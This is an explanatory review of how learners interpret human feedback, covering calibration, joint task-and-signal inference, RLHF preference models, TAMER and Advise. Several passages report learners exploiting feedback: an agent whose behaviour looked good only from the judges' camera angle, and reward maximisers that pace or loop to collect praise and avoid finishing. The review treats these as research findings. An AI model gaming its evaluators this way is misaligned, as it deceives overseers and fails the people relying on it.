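# The bootstrapping problem in learning from human feedback

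## The circle between learning a task and learning what feedback means

A machine that learns from a person's feedback needs a way to interpret it. Usually someone has defined the meaning in advance, such as that a green button means good or that five stars are better than four. The bootstrapping problem arises when no one has defined it, or when the definition is wrong. The machine then has to learn both the task and the meaning of the feedback from the same interaction, and it is not obvious how it can start learning either without the other.

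Grizou (2019), in *An intriguing AI paradigm*, describes a demonstration from his doctoral work in which a robot picks up cubes and sets them down. A person has an arrangement of the cubes in mind and says one word after each move to tell the robot whether the move was right. The person could choose any words, so "dog" for correct and "cat" for incorrect worked as well as "yes" and "no". The robot starts out knowing neither the arrangement nor what the words mean, so when it sets down a cube and hears "dog", it cannot tell from the sound whether the move was right.

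The learner is the algorithm that controls the robot, and the teacher is the person. The state is the arrangement of the cubes at a given moment, and the policy is the learner's rule for choosing an action in each state. The feedback signal is the raw input the learner receives after a move, here a sound. The interpreter is the part of the system that turns this signal into a meaning the learner can use. "Dog" is evaluative feedback because it judges a move without naming a better one. In their survey *Reinforcement learning with human advice*, Najar and Chetouani (2020) distinguish this from corrective feedback, which also indicates what the learner should have done.

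In reinforcement learning, where a learner improves by trial and error, the task takes the form of a reward, a number that says how good an action or outcome is. The learner looks for the policy π with the largest expected total:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^h R(s_h,a_h)\Big]$$

Here s and a are the state and the action at step h, H is the number of steps, and γ is a factor, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. Normally an engineer writes the reward function R. With a teacher, R is whatever the teacher wants, and the learner has to infer it from the feedback. Some teachers give a number, such as +1 or 7 out of 10, which is a scalar reward. People's numbers turn out to mislead a learner that simply adds them up. Other teachers give a word or a frown. Xie, Langford and colleagues (2021), in *Interaction-Grounded Learning*, call the verdict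 behind such a signal the latent reward, because the learner never observes it. An interpreter that outputs an estimate of the latent reward is a reward decoder.

### Two unknowns in one equation

The circle has an exact form. In the notation of Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues (2014), in *Interactive Learning from Unlabeled Instructions*, the learner holds a list of triples: the state it was in, the action a it took, and the signal e that came back. Two things are missing from the list, the task ξ that the teacher has in mind and the parameters θ that connect signals to meanings. The probability of any signal depends on both:

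$$p(e\mid s,a,\xi,\theta)=\sum_{l}p(e\mid l,\theta)\,p(l\mid s,a,\xi)$$

The sum runs over the possible meanings l, here "correct" and "incorrect". The factor on the right gives the verdict that the move deserves if the teacher wants ξ, and the other factor gives the way this teacher expresses that verdict. If the learner knows θ, it can score every candidate task by how well the task explains the signals so far. If it knows ξ instead, it can label every past signal and then fit θ by supervised learning, that is, learning from labelled examples. A learner that knows neither needs the task to label the signals and needs the labels to find the task.

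Suppose the robot puts the red cube on the blue one and the teacher says "dog", then the robot takes it off and the teacher says "cat". If the teacher wants a tower, "dog" means correct and "cat" means incorrect. If the teacher wants the cubes apart, the meanings are reversed. Both interpretations fit the feedback equally well, and repeating the two moves wouldn't help the robot choose between them. Trying different moves might, because a teacher who uses each word with only one meaning will tend to contradict the wrong interpretation eventually. Grizou's algorithm uses this consistency.

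Grizou illustrates the general problem by asking whether someone who knows neither chess nor French could learn the rules of chess from a person speaking French. With patience, a French speaker could learn chess from the lesson, and a chess player could learn the French for "bishop" and "check".

His thesis, *Learning from unlabeled interaction frames* (2014), has an easier version of the problem. A traveller in a labyrinth knows the way to every door but may open only one. An old man who knows which door hides the treasure calls out a direction at each junction, in a language the traveller does not speak. Unlike the chess pupil, the traveller has a complete list of the possible answers. The learners in the experiments had one too, since the task in the 2014 paper was always to reach one of the 25 squares of a grid. The experiments are therefore much more relevant to the labyrinth than to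 the chess lesson.

### Settling the meaning beforehand

Most systems avoid the circle because their builders break it before learning starts. The simplest way is to fix the meanings of the signals in advance. The programmer decides that one button means +1 and that a certain spoken command means "wrong", and the teacher must use those signals. Najar and Chetouani find this practice throughout the literature. They note that programming the meanings for a new task takes expert skill, and that teachers cannot use the signals they would prefer.

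Another limit is that designers cannot treat every signal this way. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) wanted agents to learn from people's faces. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, they point out that a smile can express satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration. People also react late or in anticipation, so knowing what a smile means does not settle which event it was about.

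The usual answer for signals like these is calibration, a separate session before learning starts in which researchers collect signals whose meanings they already know because they chose the task. Brain-computer interfaces, devices that act on a person's brain activity, are the standard example. Participants watch a cursor or other device move towards or away from a goal and silently judge each move, while electrodes on the scalp record the error-related potential, the brain's response to a perceived mistake. The experimenter knows the goal and can therefore label every recording. A classifier fitted to these recordings then interprets the signals in later tasks whose goal the machine does not know. Grizou says calibration works by "freezing one of the unknowns".

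Cui and colleagues used a known reward to label people's facial reactions. Seventeen people watched a simulated taxi that earned 6 points for a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. Each viewer's pay rose with the taxi's earnings, so it was reasonable to suppose that the viewers wanted the taxi to score well. A neural network then learned to predict the reward from their facial movements. The signal in the faces was faint. Six of the researchers watched the faces beside a disguised version of the game and tried to rank the three events by value. Their rankings had an average correlation of 0.21 with the true ranking, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and only one of the six did significantly better than chance.

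Calibration takes time, during which the machine does no useful work. Grizou and colleagues estimate that calibrating for error-related potentials takes 30 to 40 minutes and produces a classifier that is right about 80% of the time. In one run on recorded brain signals, they compared a 400-move calibration with their own method, which needs no calibration and had identified its first task by move 85. Over many runs, the calibrated classifiers, which were not updated afterward, also identified more wrong tasks, and shorter calibrations made this worse.

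Decoders also lose accuracy and need frequent recalibration because brain signals drift over time and differ between users (Haxel, Kapoor and colleagues, *EDAPT*, 2025). Xie and colleagues add that the sensors shift too. According to *Enabling Rapid Calibration of BCI Systems that Detect Movement-Related Cortical Potentials* (2026), only a minority of systems need just one calibration session. One of these collected 90 attempted movements once and reused the classifier on every day of therapy. EDAPT aims to eliminate calibration by training a decoder on many users and then continually adjusting it to the person wearing the electrodes. But this adjustment is supervised, so somebody or something still has to supply the true labels during use.

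Reusing other people's calibration data takes less effort. Kim (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, trained one decoder on labelled recordings from 12 people who had watched a real robot make mistakes. The decoder outputs the probability p that the person perceived an error, and 1 − p becomes the reward for a simulated robot arm that has to move a can past obstacles. Arms trained this way did about as well as arms trained on a carefully hand-designed reward, even for some people whose signals the decoder read only slightly better than chance. This is encouraging about how much decoding error a learner can tolerate, but it is weaker evidence about live teaching, because Kim replayed stored brain signals and mixed the decoded reward with the simulator's own signals for success and collision.

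### A strong and a weak version

The cube robot faces the strong version of the problem, in which the meaning of the signal is unknown. Grizou, Lopes and Oudeyer (2013), in *Robot Learning Simultaneously a Task and How to Interpret Human Instructions*, studied it in simulation with spoken words that could mean good and bad or directions such as "left". They found that unknown words made learning more efficient even for a robot that already knew what some other words meant. *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (2019) studies a milder case. The robot can detect that the teacher is pointing but doesn't know which action the gesture means. It also receives a reward or evaluative feedback that it already understands, which it can use to start working out the gesture's meaning.

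In the weak version, everyone agrees that the teacher has given a rating or said which of two attempts is better. The learner still needs a rule for inferring what the teacher wants from that answer. That rule is an assumption and may be wrong.

This is the version that matters for chatbots. Developers train large language models partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and a reward model learns from the comparisons. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lays out, the statistics behind this rest on an assumed model of choice. For two attempts A and B, the common form, which Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call the prevalent approach, is

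$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(R(B)-R(A)\big)}$$

Suppose the learner assumes that the teacher picks A over B 73% of the time when A is one unit of reward better, and 88% of the time when it is two units better. If the learner sees A win 73% of the time, it infers a gap of one unit. But if the teacher was tired and only half as sensitive to differences as the learner assumes, the true gap is two units. If the teacher is equally tired throughout, every inferred gap is too small by the same factor, which doesn't affect the choice of policy. But if the teacher is more careful about some comparisons than others, the gaps are wrong by different factors, and the learner can end up preferring the wrong policy.

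Researchers have measured this carelessness by asking people calibration questions for which the true reward was already known. Kaufmann and colleagues judge this infeasible for most tasks, because if the true reward were known, nobody would need the feedback. The weak version of the problem is therefore circular too, since we need the reward to check the rule and the rule to infer the reward.

The rule can be wrong in several ways. The teacher may be judging something other than what happened. Kaufmann and colleagues recount a case in which an agent learned behaviour that looked good only from the human judges' camera angle. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, address this kind of error by modelling what the judge believes the system did and interpreting the feedback accordingly. The learner may also be wrong about the options the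 teacher had. A teacher who could only choose between bad and worse will choose bad, and a learner that assumes "good" was also available will conclude that the teacher likes bad. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), the extreme form of this mistake drives a robot strongly towards the opposite of the true reward. A learner can therefore understand the format of the feedback perfectly and still do as badly as if it had swapped "dog" and "cat".

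*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one worrying and one reassuring result about how small errors in the assumed model of the human affect rewards inferred from demonstrations. The worrying result is that, for continuous actions and any set of recorded demonstrations, there is a possible human who differs arbitrarily little from the assumed model but whose true reward is far from the inferred one, with a squared error more than half the largest possible value. But this hypothetical human deviates from the model at exactly the recorded actions, which real people have no reason to do.

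More encouragingly, they showed that the expected error in the inferred reward shrinks in proportion to the error in the human model, provided behaviour responds smoothly to reward. Roughly, if an action becomes less likely as some reward rises, it must not become more likely again as that reward rises further. This is a real restriction, because they also give a simple navigation problem that violates it. In their tests on grid worlds and a lunar-landing game, with simulated biases and one drawn from human demonstrations, small errors in the model did not produce large errors in the reward. Most ordinary mistakes in the human model are therefore probably tolerable, though a learner cannot easily tell from its own data whether its mistake is one of these.

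The oldest remedy researchers have tried is to choose one fixed interpretation of the feedback, apply it throughout and accept the errors. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extended this approach to many kinds of feedback. They interpreted demonstrations, comparisons and even a person switching the robot off as choices the person makes, more or less rationally, in light of the reward. Another remedy is to ask people an easier question. Kaufmann and colleagues note that a score for a single attempt has no reference point, whereas a comparison provides one.

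Joint learning infers the meaning of the feedback signals along with the task. Because the learner isn't told what the signals mean, it needs some other assumption. Grizou and colleagues mainly assume that the teacher uses signals consistently while pursuing one of a known set of tasks. Xie and colleagues assume, among other things, that random behaviour mostly fails. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (2026) extends this approach to tasks of several steps, training first a reward decoder and then a policy without ever observing a reward.

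## Why people's numerical rewards mislead a reward-maximising learner

The simplest way to interpret a teacher's number is to treat it as the reward itself. When the teacher sends +1, the learner records a reward of +1 for whatever it has just done, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm learns from these rewards. This needs no calibration and no model of the teacher, but it assumes that people assign rewards the way an engineer would, and they mostly don't.

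The reward function R, which in its general form also depends on the next state s′, stays the same throughout learning, so a move that earns +1 today earns +1 next week. Each reward refers to the move that has just happened. Because the learner maximises the discounted total, the worth of an action includes everything that the action makes possible later. If we leave chance events aside, this gives

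$$Q(s,a)=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

where Q(s, a) is the largest total the learner can collect after taking action a in state s. Because of the second term, a reward for one move also raises the value of the moves that lead up to it. If opening an oven earns +1, walking to the oven becomes worth something too. This is how a learner can master a long task from a few rewards, but it also means that a misplaced reward distorts much more than one move.

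### What teachers did with a reward slider

For years researchers let people supply the rewards for robots and game characters and treated those rewards like any others. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006) tested whether that was reasonable. In its video game, Sophie's Kitchen, a virtual robot called Sophie has to learn to bake a cake by putting flour and eggs in a bowl, stirring them with a spoon, pouring the batter into a tray and putting the tray in the oven. The game has about 10,000 states, with two to seven actions in each. Sophie learned by Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates Q by trial and error.

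Eighteen people trained the robot, and their pay depended on how much of the cake it could finish alone. At any moment they could use the mouse to send a number between −1 and 1. They could also click on an object to show that a message was about it. The algorithm ignored these clicks, which the researchers recorded only to find out what the teachers meant.

The instructions described the messages as feedback and ruled out telling Sophie what to do, but many people tried to anyway. Feedback about an object should concern the one the robot used last, but for eight of the 18 participants, fewer than half of the rewards about objects did. Fifteen participants praised a bowl or tray that stood empty on the shelf. Leaving it there is no part of baking a cake, so the praise must have meant "use this next". The algorithm, however, credited the praise to whatever Sophie had just done, such as turning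 towards the shelf or putting the eggs back on it.

People also praised much more than they punished. On average 69.8% of a participant's rewards were positive, and most participants already leaned this way in the first quarter of training, when the robot was still getting most things wrong. Some said they thought the robot would learn better from praise. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people may also have felt ignored when they punished the robot, because a Q-learner doesn't react visibly to punishment. Their data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

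Finally, the teachers changed their habits as they worked out how the robot learned. The number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training, although the researchers had expected it to fall as people got used to the game. By the third quarter, many people were giving about one reward for every action. In interviews, they said they had come to see that their feedback was helping, even though the robot did not respond at once. Many also tried clicking on objects, noticed that it made no difference and stopped. The reward for a given move therefore depended partly on what the teacher currently believed about the robot, which is not part of the state that the algorithm observes.

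Despite these problems, 17 of the 18 participants taught Sophie the task. The study was small, and a software fault interrupted four sessions. It is good evidence about how people teach, but it did not compare Sophie with a learner that interpreted the same rewards differently. The researchers later built such learners. According to MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen* page, an agent designed around these teaching habits learned faster and more effectively.

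### How praise can keep a learner from finishing

The habit of praising becomes a serious problem when a learner adds the praise up. Suppose a door is three steps away. The teacher gives +1 for each step towards it and −0.5 for each step back, and the learner's discount is 0.9. Walking straight to the door is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Stepping forward and back for ever is worth

$$\frac{1-0.5\times 0.9}{1-0.9^2}=\frac{0.55}{0.19}\approx 2.89$$

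so pacing beats arriving. The learner can do better still by taking two steps forward and then pacing in front of the door, which is worth about 3.61. The teacher praised every good step and punished every bad one, and the best response to those numbers is never to go through the door.

Ho, Cushman and colleagues, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), call such a loop a positive reward cycle, meaning any sequence of moves that returns the learner to where it started with a discounted total reward above zero. The teacher in the example could remove the incentive to loop by punishing each step back with more than 0.71, or by giving more than about 2.1 for the final step, but few people would work this out while watching a robot.

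The designer can also lower the discount factor. Below about 0.82, the learner in the example goes through the door because it gives too little weight to later praise. Sophie's discount factor was 0.75, which may partly explain why so many people managed to teach it to bake the cake. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone found the same looping problem, which they call "positive circuits", in learners that gave a lot of weight to future rewards, and traced it to people's bias towards positive reward.

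A learner that hardly looks ahead avoids the loops. But if it considers only the next reward, it can't use what it has learned about one step to plan the steps before it, so the teacher has to comment on every step.

### Rewards as incentives and rewards as messages

Positive reward cycles also help researchers find out what teachers intend by their rewards. A teacher who uses rewards as incentives for a learner that wants as many as possible should avoid creating cycles, or remove them once the learner starts to exploit them. But a teacher who uses rewards to tell the learner whether each move was correct has no reason to avoid cycles.

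Ho, Littman and colleagues first used this test in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), and the 2019 paper reanalysed their data and added several experiments. The task was to teach a virtual dog to walk into a house along a path without stepping in the garden. The map had nine tiles, and the correct route took four steps, two up and two to the right. Teachers responded to each step on a scale that ran from a mild electric shock, through scolding, doing nothing and praise, to a few treats. The researchers coded these responses from −1 to 1.

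In the first experiment, 39 people saw 24 different dogs each take a single step, which covered every possible move on the map. Under their rewards, a dog that went up the path, cut back through the garden and returned to the start would have earned an average of +1.20, and the loop's total was positive for 36 of the 39 people. When asked, about nine in ten said that a dog would rather have two scoldings and four praises than nothing at all, so few of them seem to have thought that dogs mind a scolding much more than they enjoy praise.

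The responses fell into two large groups. Fifteen teachers rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded any step that stayed on the path, even one that led away from the house. This creates an even easier loop, because the dog can collect treats by walking up and down the path. The researchers had not predicted this second pattern, and it shows that people's rewards only approximately signal correctness. The 2015 analysis found just one teacher whose rewards looked like a set of incentives.

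To test whether people use rewards as messages only because scolding and praise are words, the researchers recruited 80 more people. Half used a purely physical scale, from a shock to a biscuit with a tap and a rub in between, and half used a purely verbal one. There was no detectable difference, as 36 of 40 teachers produced a loop with the physical scale and 35 of 40 with the verbal scale.

A more serious objection is that real teachers phase out rewards once the learner understands the task. In the next experiment, 37 people taught a dog that the researchers had programmed to improve over several days whatever the teacher did. Rewards shrank, but the loop's total reward still averaged +0.67 on the last day. When another 41 teachers watched a dog behave perfectly for seven straight days, the average fell to +0.19, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. This weakens the case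 somewhat, since a patient teacher may eventually remove that loop without meaning to. However, the teachers were still rewarding the steps along the path, and the researchers checked only one loop.

The last set of experiments put the two kinds of learner in front of live teachers. Some dogs ran standard reward-maximising algorithms. Others treated each response as evidence about which policy the teacher had in mind:

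$$P(\pi^*\mid h)\;\propto\;P(\pi^*)\prod_i P(f_i\mid s_i,a_i,\pi^*)$$

Here π* is the policy the teacher wants, h is the history so far and f is the teacher's response to the i-th move. The learner starts with a list of possible policies, 2,592 of them in one version, and gives more weight to those that would make the teacher's responses likely. Praise is likely when a move matches the target policy, and punishment is likely when it does not. Grizou and colleagues use the same kind of inference to find a task, but here the designers have already decided what praise means. A loop is harmless for this learner because repeated praise for a step only confirms what it has already inferred.

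In each of three studies, 180 people trained a learner for ten game days. All the learners learned to stay on the path, but only those that treated rewards as evidence regularly went into the house. The reward maximisers lingered to collect praise. Teachers who saw this did not reduce their rewards for steps on the path, and in some comparisons they gave slightly more. The results were much the same when the game replaced the dog with a four-year-old boy whom people had to teach to avoid a white carpet.

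In simulations, all the algorithms learned the task from a teacher who punished moves into the garden or backwards along the path and gave a large reward only for entering the house. Real teachers didn't teach that way. They also tended to do worse with reward maximisers that planned ahead, which were better optimisers, than with those that learned by habit.

These experiments are strong evidence that people don't use rewards purely as incentives, but weaker evidence about what people do instead. Both formal models describe learners, and Ho and colleagues did not fit either of them to the teachers' responses, so we can't tell how much of a typical teacher's behaviour each would explain. They did fit regressions that used the day and the type of learner to predict whether that day's training succeeded. The type of learner had a reliable effect, but a standard measure of fit that runs from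 0 to 1 was only 0.10, 0.26 and 0.37 in the three studies. The researchers also accept that people may mix the two strategies, and that praise may work as a sign of correctness partly because it is pleasant to receive.

Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, explain the mismatch by distinguishing reward from value. A reward is a feature of one experience, such as the taste of honey. The value of an action includes the future rewards it leads to, so opening a honey jar has value even though the act itself has no taste. They argue that human feedback works best as information about value. In one of their examples, a toddler is struggling to open a box. Her mother smiles, encourages her and leaves the room, and the child keeps trying. If the smiles had been the reward, she would have had no reason to continue after her mother left.

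Suppose the teacher wants only that the learner reach a door three steps away, and reaching it gives a reward of 1. With a discount of 0.9, the three steps have values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1. If the teacher reports these numbers and the learner treats them as rewards rather than values, walking to the door appears to be worth 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.81 × 1 = 2.43. That is three times the correct value of 0.81, because the learner has counted the reward for reaching the door once at every step.

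### The same step earns praise and then punishment

Even a learner that treats numerical rewards as messages needs to know how the teacher judges each move. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) showed that teachers do not always give the same move the same verdict, as they would if they compared each move with the ideal one.

Their participants also trained a virtual dog, which had to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing green ones. Before training, the researchers described the dog as "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task and showed examples. A bad dog walked through the green tiles, an alright dog avoided them but took a longer route, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. For two rounds the dog behaved as described. In the third round every dog took the "alright" route, and the researchers compared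 participants' responses to its first step, which was the same for everyone.

People who had been watching a bad dog gave this step an average of +9.8 on a scale from −50 to 50, with a median of +24. The average was −18.3 among people who had been watching an alright dog and −10.8 among those who had been watching a good dog. No fixed reward function can produce these results, because the state, the action and the next state were the same in all three groups.

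MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that teachers judge an action by comparing it with what the learner usually does. Suppose three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3. While the learner usually chooses the worst, the middle action is an improvement of 1 and deserves praise. Once the learner usually chooses the best, the middle action is worse by 1 and deserves criticism. When the learner always chooses the best action, praise stops because that action is no better than usual.

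The data fit this account only roughly. An alright dog that repeated its usual route had neither improved nor got worse, so it should have received about zero, yet its mean score was the lowest of the three. The difference between the alright and good conditions was also not statistically significant. A simpler explanation for those two groups is that people were impatient with a dog that was not taking the shortest route. The bad dog's history had a much clearer effect, which is enough on its own to rule out a fixed reward.

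Earlier researchers had noticed that teachers reward less as training goes on, but that could have been fatigue. Fatigue is a less likely explanation for a change from praise to punishment. If teachers praise a good move less because the learner has mastered it, a reward maximiser will lower its estimate of the move's value and may abandon it. In *Social is special*, Ho and colleagues report that machines trained on human rewards have often unlearned their early lessons or picked up unintended behaviour that their trainers didn't notice.

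### Late responses and drifting standards

The timing of people's rewards also misleads the learner. MacGlashan and colleagues put the typical delay between an event and a person's response at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. Their robot chose a new action every 33 milliseconds, so it had taken 6 to 24 more actions by the time a response arrived. A learner that credits the most recent action will nearly always credit the wrong one. Shifting every response back by a fixed interval helps, but it makes matters worse when the teacher rewards a move the robot has not made yet, as Sophie's teachers did.

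People's standards also change while they watch. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, studied recordings of 50 people who had continuously rated game-playing agents on a scale from −1 to 1, in sessions of five or ten minutes. Ratings often differed sharply between moments that were far apart in time but nearly identical on screen. Ji and Chen attribute this to people rewarding an agent for exploring at first and later expecting it to make progress.

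Plots and selected examples show that people rated similar moments inconsistently, but they don't show whether this came from a rising standard or noise. Ji and Chen's remedy provides better evidence. They turned the ratings into comparisons, but only between moments within about five seconds of each other, when a person's standard has had little time to change. Agents trained on these comparisons did worse when the researchers removed the time limit, as we would expect if standards drift. Among the 15 raters who had done best on cognitive tests, the method beat a model that predicted the ratings directly. Across all 50, it did slightly worse than that model in the treasure hunt, so some raters were probably inconsistent even within five seconds.

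Drift can continue for much longer than a training session. In *Moral Change or Noise* (2025), 404 people who completed at least three sessions answered some of the same questions each time, weighing different patients' characteristics against each other. Their answers were less stable when a question involved more trade-offs or when they found it harder. The researchers also fitted models of each person's preferences, and the models from two sessions agreed less the longer the gap between them.

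### How much of the problem is the number

A direct comparison gives only partial support for having people say "good" or "bad" instead of giving numbers. Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"*, asked 90 online workers to judge a robot arm that was trying to press a green button. Half clicked "good" or "bad", and the other half gave a score from 0 to 10. Each person watched 200 three-second clips and was not told that the second hundred were identical to the first.

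People who clicked "good" or "bad" gave the same verdict both times on 76.3% of the clips, while people who gave scores repeated the exact score only 25.2% of the time. Allowing a one-point difference raised this to 58.2%, and a two-point difference raised it to 77.7%, no worse than the binary result.

Someone clicking at random would agree with themselves half the time on the binary task and about 41% of the time on the 11-point scale with two points of leeway. This is only a rough check, because real ratings bunch together, which makes chance agreement more likely, but it suggests that the result isn't just an effect of the wider margin.

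People who clicked buttons to give binary feedback reversed themselves on nearly a quarter of the clips, even though the task was very easy to judge. Most participants in both groups also shifted their average feedback between the two halves, usually upwards. On a stricter statistical test, the pattern of feedback changed for 15 of the 45 people who clicked buttons and 27 of the 45 who gave scores. Scores therefore drifted more often, but binary feedback drifted too.

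Yu and colleagues also calculated how closely binary feedback and scores followed the quantities that common learning algorithms try to estimate from feedback, such as the value of an action or how much better it is than the learner's usual choice. They found no significant difference between the two. This is evidence against the idea that scores are merely a noisier version of the same information, though it doesn't prove that the two are equally good.

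A bigger difficulty with scores is deciding where zero is. Most people would take 3 out of 10 to mean "bad", but a learner that adds up the scores still gains three points from a bad move. If each step towards the door earned 8 and each step back earned 3, walking to the door would be worth about 22 and pacing back and forth for ever about 56. Yu and colleagues had to subtract five from every raw score before training because their learning algorithm, TAMER, does badly without negative feedback.

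They then tried a better conversion, called STEADY, which sorts each person's scores into a positive and a negative group as they arrive and weights each score by how clearly it belongs to its group. The researchers trained one model on each person's feedback and ran it on the real robot, where the possible totals ranged from −50 to 14. Models trained with STEADY earned 4.22 more on average than models trained on binary feedback and 5.12 more than models trained on scores with five subtracted. The scores did contain extra information, which became useful once the learner no longer used them directly as rewards. The experiment covered only one simple task, though, and people rated recorded clips of a robot that did not respond to them.

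Numerical rewards also mislead a learner because people score the same behaviour differently. In the study by Yu and colleagues, the average scorer's pattern of feedback differed significantly from that of 84% of the other scorers, even though they had all watched the same clips. The figure for binary feedback was 58%. A learner that pools raw scores from several teachers therefore mixes different scales. Ji and Chen found that, in their two harder games, training a separate reward model on each person's feedback and combining the models' outputs by vote worked better than training a single model on all the feedback.

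Ratings can still work well when people rate recordings rather than a live learner. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated short recordings of simulated agents, and the learning method used the ratings to rank the recordings. Agents trained on these human ratings did only slightly worse than agents trained on simulated ratings, though with only eight raters this is a modest test. Because the recordings were fixed, the raters had no learner to encourage or guide, and a late response could not be credited to the wrong move.

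## Rules fixed in advance for reading feedback

A robot reaches a junction and turns left, and its teacher presses a button marked +1. The robot's designer has to decide beforehand how the robot will interpret this press. It could count as a reward for the robot to collect, as a rating of the left turn, as evidence that left is the best move, or as a sign that the robot has done better than usual. Researchers have built algorithms on all four rules, and each algorithm learns well from some teachers and badly from others.

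### The press as a reward to add up

Q-learning, the algorithm that Sophie used, treats the press as a reward f and updates its estimate of the move's value:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\big[f+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\big]$$

The learning rate α sets how far one observation moves the estimate. If all the estimates start at zero and α is 0.2, the press raises the value of turning left to 0.2. The move that brought the robot to the junction later gains a share of that 0.2, so the rule suits a teacher who rewards only what has value in the task itself, such as reaching the goal.

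The rule fails for a teacher who praises every correct move in a task that ends. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) considers a teacher who sends 1 whenever the learner does what the teacher would have done, and 0 otherwise. A learner that always agrees with this teacher collects 1 + γ + γ² + …, and every disagreement removes a term. Maximising the total therefore produces exactly the behaviour the teacher wants.

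But the argument holds only if the sum of rewards runs forever. MacGlashan and colleagues ran Q-learning in a grid world with a simulated teacher who gave a reward of 1 for each correct move and 5 for reaching the goal, which ended the trial. The learner fell into positive reward cycles and kept trying to avoid ending the trial.

### The press as a verdict to predict

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, got rid of the sum. Their method, TAMER, keeps a prediction Ĥ(s, a) of the feedback that the teacher would give for each action. In its simplest form, a press of size h corrects the prediction:

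$$\hat H(s,a)\leftarrow \hat H(s,a)+\alpha\,[\,h-\hat H(s,a)\,]$$

The learner then takes the action with the highest prediction. With the same learning rate as before, the press raises the prediction for turning left from 0 to 0.2 but doesn't change the prediction for the previous move. Knox and Stone argue that it doesn't need to, because an attentive teacher considers where a move leads before judging it. Learning from the teacher then becomes ordinary supervised learning, and the learner gains nothing by walking in circles.

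TAMER also leaves exploration to the teacher. When the teacher punishes a bad move, the feedback predicted for that move falls until another move has a higher prediction, and the robot tries that one instead. If the teacher never punishes, the robot can get stuck on the first move that earned praise, which is probably why Yu and colleagues had to subtract five from their raters' scores.

Because people respond late, the learner needs a further rule for matching each response to a move. Knox and Stone assume that each press is about a single recent move, and they divide the credit among recent moves by how likely each is to be the one the teacher meant. In one of their tasks the learner acted about every 0.15 seconds, and they assumed that a response comes between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds after its cause, with every delay in that range equally likely. If the press comes just as a move ends, that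 move gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

Nine people trained TAMER to play Tetris. By its third game it was clearing about 66 lines, while the closest comparable method, which learned without a teacher, cleared 5 at that stage and peaked at 50 after 120 games. Methods that searched directly for a good policy eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but they needed thousands of games. In Mountain Car, where a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, TAMER with 19 human teachers beat a standard learner for about five attempts before the standard learner caught up. Human feedback sped up early learning but led to lower peak performance. The trainers had practised on one or two earlier learners, so a complete beginner might not do as well. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) later extended the method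 to deep neural networks.

TAMER assumes that the teacher's rating of a move stays roughly the same over time and already takes the future into account. The first assumption fails if the teacher praises the robot less as it improves. The second fails if the teacher only rewards reaching the goal, because the predicted rating for every earlier move stays at zero.

MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated the second failure on a real robot that was supposed to stay still whenever it saw a ball and drive forward if it saw only a cylinder. They taught it to stay with many quick presses, which add up to a large number, and then taught it to drive forward. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed, and they rewarded it with a single +1. The robot then drove forward. Suppose it had predicted 4 for staying and 3 for driving. With a learning rate of 0.5, a reward of 1 lowers the prediction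 for staying from 4 to 2.5, so driving forward now has the higher prediction.

### The press as evidence about the best action

In *Policy Shaping* (2013), Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues use the press to update the probability that turning left is right. Their algorithm, Advise, has one parameter for the teacher, the consistency C, which is the probability that a label of "right" or "wrong" is correct. If d is the number of approvals minus the number of disapprovals for an action in a given state, then

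$$P(\text{right})=\frac{C^{d}}{C^{d}+(1-C)^{d}}$$

This follows from Bayes' rule if the action is equally likely to be good or bad at the start. A good action gets each approval with probability C and each disapproval with probability 1 − C, and a bad action swaps these probabilities. Opposite labels cancel when we compare the two possibilities, so only the difference d matters.

With C = 0.8, the probability is 0.8 after one approval, 0.94 after two, and 0.2 when disapprovals outnumber approvals by one. Each approval multiplies the odds by 4. Repeated praise does no harm, as with the evidence-based learners that Ho and colleagues tested.

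If exactly one action is best in each state, the learner has to compare the actions. Suppose the balance at the junction is +2 for left, 0 for going straight on and −1 for right. The weights are 4², 4⁰ and 4⁻¹, or 16, 1 and 0.25, so left is the best action with probability 0.93. Advise works alongside a reinforcement learner that receives the task's own rewards, and multiplies the two sets of probabilities. If the reinforcement learner has given left, straight on and right probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the combined probability of turning left is 0.85.

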